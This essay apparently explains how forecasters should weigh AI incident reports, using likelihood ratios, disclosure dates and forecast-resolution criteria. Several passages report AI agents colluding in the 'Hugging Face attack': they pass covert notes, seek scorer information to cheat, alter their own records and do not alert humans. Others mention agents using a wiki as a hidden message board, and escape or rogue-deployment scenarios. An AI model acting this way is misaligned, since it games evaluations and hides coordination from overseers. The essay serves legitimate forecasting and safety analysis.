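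The result is only as accurate as the estimate of exposure. If there were really 2 million attempts in the second year, the success rate didn't change. Developers can count runs on their own servers, but nobody can count all the runs of a model that people download. For those models, a forecaster has to estimate exposure from rough substitutes, such as the amount of computing that people rent to run them, and should give a range.

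Disclosure is haphazard even at the leading companies. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, host Dwarkesh Patel suggests that the public knows about the July attack only because the agents hit an outside company. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. Some of this activity took place in May, but the public learned of it only around the start of September, and OpenAI seems to have known about it many months earlier. Anyone counting incidents by publication date would add this case to a surge in late summer. Reports should give the dates of the event, its discovery and its disclosure, so that forecasters can count incidents by when they happened.

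Disclosure also affects what a forecaster can infer when no report appears. Suppose the 0.60 and 0.45 in the worked case were calculated by multiplying 0.80 and 0.60, the chances that such a break-in happens and comes to light, by a 75% chance that the victim publishes. If no report appears, the forecast should fall from 30% to 24%. If a law made every victim publish, the absence of a report would lower the forecast from 30% to 18%. A report would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.33, because the law raises both probabilities in the same proportion.

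### Several reports on one event

Forecasters can multiply likelihood ratios only if each new piece of evidence would be a surprise even to someone who knew the earlier ones. For two reports, the combined ratio is the first report's ratio multiplied by

P(second report | first report, yes) / P(second report | first report, no)

Suppose three newspapers repeat the company's finding of little steering. Once the finding is public, newspapers would repeat it about equally often whether the answer was yes or no, so the second and third ratios are close to 1 and the forecast should stay at 68%. Treating the three reports as independent would give a ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and raise the forecast to 98%.

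The Hugging Face attack shows how easily this can happen. Platformer reported that two new accounts had prompted more discussion within days of METR's report. The first was by Cotra, who had helped write METR's report, so it largely reinterpreted the same evidence. A second investigation adds more if it uses different records. In the example where investigators sometimes overlook heavy steering, an independent team that rules out this mistake would raise the forecast from 57% back to 68%.

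Separate incidents can also share a cause. Several of Anthropic's 2026 incidents happened in test environments that came from the same partner and had a connection left open by mistake. In the worked case, suppose criminals use the same agent to break into two more companies through the same weak supplier. After the first success, each of these break-ins had perhaps a 90% chance of happening if the answer is yes and an 80% chance if it is no. Each therefore has a ratio of 1.125, and together they move the forecast from 68% to 73%.

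Copies of one model are similar even when they can't communicate. Cotra argues in the interview that what one copy does is strong evidence about what the others would do in the same position. Ten copies that behave alike are therefore good evidence about that model, but they add little to a forecast about models from other developers. An incident involving another developer's model, with different software and a different target, would usually add more to that forecast than a tenth copy.

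### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Cotra had published probabilities for extreme outcomes six months before the Hugging Face attack, which makes her one of the few people whose update outsiders can try to measure. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave these chances for the end of the year:

| Outcome by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research: the leading company could dismiss its technical staff and slow down by less than 25% | 10% |
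| AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field at similar cost | 5% |
| AI that could survive and multiply if all humans died | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control: AI systems that nobody controls and that even the US military could not stop | 0.5% |

Her views had started to change before the attack. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published with about ten months of the year still to go, described her January forecasts for software engineering as much too conservative.

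In August, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* listed five things its author had got wrong before investigating. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, but hundreds had worked together. She had read that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and thought this might be a garbled account of something ordinary. She had expected the agents to want answers to copy, but came to believe that most wanted information about the scorer. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to try so hard to alter their own records.

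She did not give a new probability for any of the January outcomes. She said the attack felt more than half of the way to an AI takeover, but something can be halfway to happening and still be unlikely. Her published words are consistent with the attack raising her estimate of unrecoverable loss of control from 0.5% to 5%, which would imply a likelihood ratio of about 10, or from 0.5% to 1%, which would imply a ratio of about 2.

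Her new forecast also concerns a different event, the ability to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. Such a deployment could exist without making loss of control unrecoverable. In the interview, she said that setting one up will quite likely be possible within six months unless security improves dramatically, and that it might be possible already. Because the forecast depends on security, it won't have failed if companies tighten their security and no such deployment appears.

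Others disagreed about how much the attack should change anyone's mind. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, written before Cotra's post, argues that little about the hack was new. Clark (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot", mainly because of how the agents communicated and how selflessly they acted. He gave no number either. Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and hides other issues.

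Some of this disagreement may come from different likelihoods, even among people who accept the same facts. Someone who thought such an attack was 90% likely if AI companies were on course to lose control, and 80% likely if they weren't, has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 and should barely change their forecast. Someone whose figures were 50% and 10% has a ratio of 5 and should change theirs much more. The first person may still be more worried because they started from a higher prior. But people easily feel afterwards that they saw an event coming, and nobody can check this without forecasts written before July.

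Patel is a partial exception because, unlike most commentators on the attack, he made a prediction specific enough for the evidence to refute. He was interviewing Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, while the investigation was still confidential, and argued that a conspiracy among AI agents would collapse as soon as one of them told a human. Cotra later told him that a search of about 1,200 transcripts had found only half a dozen moments when an agent considered alerting anyone, and that none had done so. Patel conceded that he had been wrong about this and several other objections.

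The sceptics have a reasonable case about hacking ability, since tests had already shown that leading models could carry out long attacks. Cotra has the better case on propensity, because few people had publicly predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to cheat. Forecasts about large groups of agents should therefore have changed a good deal.

### Which way forecasters have erred

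A forecaster's past errors can improve the prior. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

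| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark (Todd's forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd's forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
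| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts, though higher than most, were still too low. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would continue at a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread growth on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees an agent's success rate rise from 2% to 4% might dismiss the change as only two points, although three more doublings would take it to 32%.

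Forecasters haven't always erred in this direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue. Todd agrees that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far, and thinks his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

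Hacking is one of the areas where forecasters were too cautious even in 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, was 20 percentage points too low. That is a reason to raise the prior on the downloadable model. If similar events that forecasters put at 30% had happened 40% of the time, the forecaster should start at 40%. The forecaster would then move to 47% after the thin report, 77% after a report showing little steering, and 16% after one showing heavy steering.

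Forecasters should correct for people's usual underestimation of AI only once, in the prior. A forecaster who also inflates the likelihood ratio of every alarming report for this reason repeats the correction with each report. Todd's misses are also less independent than they look, because many have the same cause, the faster trend after 2024. If that trend slowed, many forecasts corrected upwards would be too high at the same time.

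### The developer's expectations, in writing

Incident reports should include what the developer or evaluator expected before the event, as recorded in a dated document. Very few do today. The people who built or tested a system usually know more about it than any outsider, so their surprise is useful evidence. But a statement afterwards that the behaviour was "unexpected" could mean that they had thought it 20% likely, thought it one in a million, or never considered it.

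For the simulated network in the worked case, an evaluator's entry might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Written | 3 March 2027, the day before the first run |
| Expected success | 2 of 10 attempts, with an 80% range of 0 to 4 |
| Chance of any action outside the test network | 1% per run |
| Reasoning | The previous version succeeded once in 10 attempts |
| Result | 7 of 10 attempts; no action outside the network |
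| Copy held by | An outside evaluator, since 3 March |

If a model succeeds seven times when its evaluators thought far fewer successes were possible, their other estimates for it may also be too low. If they had expected seven, the result would support their understanding of the model and give a forecaster less reason to change forecasts that already relied on that understanding.

Written expectations also make it possible to check claims about rare events. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 1% chance per run that an agent will leave the test network, then carries out 100 independent runs. If the estimate were right, one or two escapes would be unremarkable, but five or more would occur only about one time in 300. After five escapes, nobody should rely on the 1% estimate for the next model.

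Vague predictions are much less useful than precise ones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for publicly predicting powerful AI by early 2027, but says a more precise prediction with intermediate milestones would have been better. Its author had to supply a more exact definition before estimating the chance at around 6%. Cotra's January forecasts are a better model because most include a threshold and a date.

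Companies have good reason to resist disclosing their forecasts, because a memo that put the risk of a break-in at 5% would look bad in court if the company went ahead with the test and the break-in happened. Staff might then write nothing, or inflate every risk so that no outcome could embarrass them. Companies could solve part of this problem by depositing the forecasts with an outside evaluator, who would publish them only if there was an incident. The evaluator should also score all the forecasts once a year, including those for tests where nothing went wrong. Otherwise the public would see only the forecasts that preceded incidents, and inflated risk estimates would look accurate.

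### Using reports to settle forecast questions

Forecasters also need incident reports to determine whose predictions were right. *State of AI Report*, an annual review, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing, 57% if they count for half and 67% if they count in full. How unclear cases are scored therefore matters more than most differences between good forecasters.

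Four of the nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) show how much a forecast's wording affects how easily it can be settled. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule for purchases by AI agents, which should be easy to check in the companies' published rules. Another is that a US regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal stock move to AI agents. This is also fairly clear, because it depends on the official body's conclusion and not on the actual cause of the move.

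The third forecast is that an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks after working for customers for a month, with the underlying model unchanged. To settle it, someone would need the number of tasks before and after, evidence that they were equally difficult, and the exact model version. A company that reported only "50% fewer failures" might have given its agent easier tasks.

The fourth is that an "AI-led" cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, the numbers that would let a thief run it. In GTG-1002's campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Without a list of human decision points, graders could disagree about whether such an attack was "AI-led". The victim would also have to disclose that the thieves got all the weights, which it might not know or want to admit.

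Missing details caused similar problems for Cotra's forecasts. She predicted that AI companies' combined annualised revenue would nearly quadruple during 2025, from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. The starting figure may have been too low, however. If it was $6.4 billion, revenue grew less than fivefold, not nearly sevenfold, and her forecast was only somewhat too cautious. She also notes that precise forecasts of what AI can do would have to specify how much computing power it may use. She doubts this usually matters much, but it clearly can on long hacking tasks.

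The question about the downloadable model could fall apart in any of these ways:

| Missing field | The argument that would follow |
|---|---|
| Model version and release date | Could anyone download this version before the deadline, or only a later one? |
| Scaffold | Does software that contains hints about the network count as human help? |
| Human decision points | Was approving a step "help" if the person always agreed? |
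| Number of attempts | Were the five reported successes out of 10 attempts or 40? |
| Computing budget | Does a success that cost $50,000 count? |
| Date of the event | Does a test from December 2027 count if the report appears in March 2028? |

This question is about the success rate on a specified network, so a controlled test with a known number of attempts would settle it. A report on a break-in at a real company, however thorough, could only change the forecast.

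These gaps lower the forecast if a question resolves "no" whenever the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the forecaster puts the event at 68% but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the decisive report will omit the number of attempts. The chance of a "yes" is then 0.68 × 0.75 = 51%. Anyone who reads that 51% as a capability forecast would underestimate the probability of the event by 17 percentage points.

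Question writers can prevent many of these disputes. They should name the organisation whose report will count, define "unaided", set a computing limit and allow time for late reports. For example, a question about tests completed in 2027 could accept anything published by June 2028. Question writers should also state what happens if a field is missing. Cancelling the question is usually better than defaulting to "no", because that default would reward forecasters for predicting poor record-keeping.
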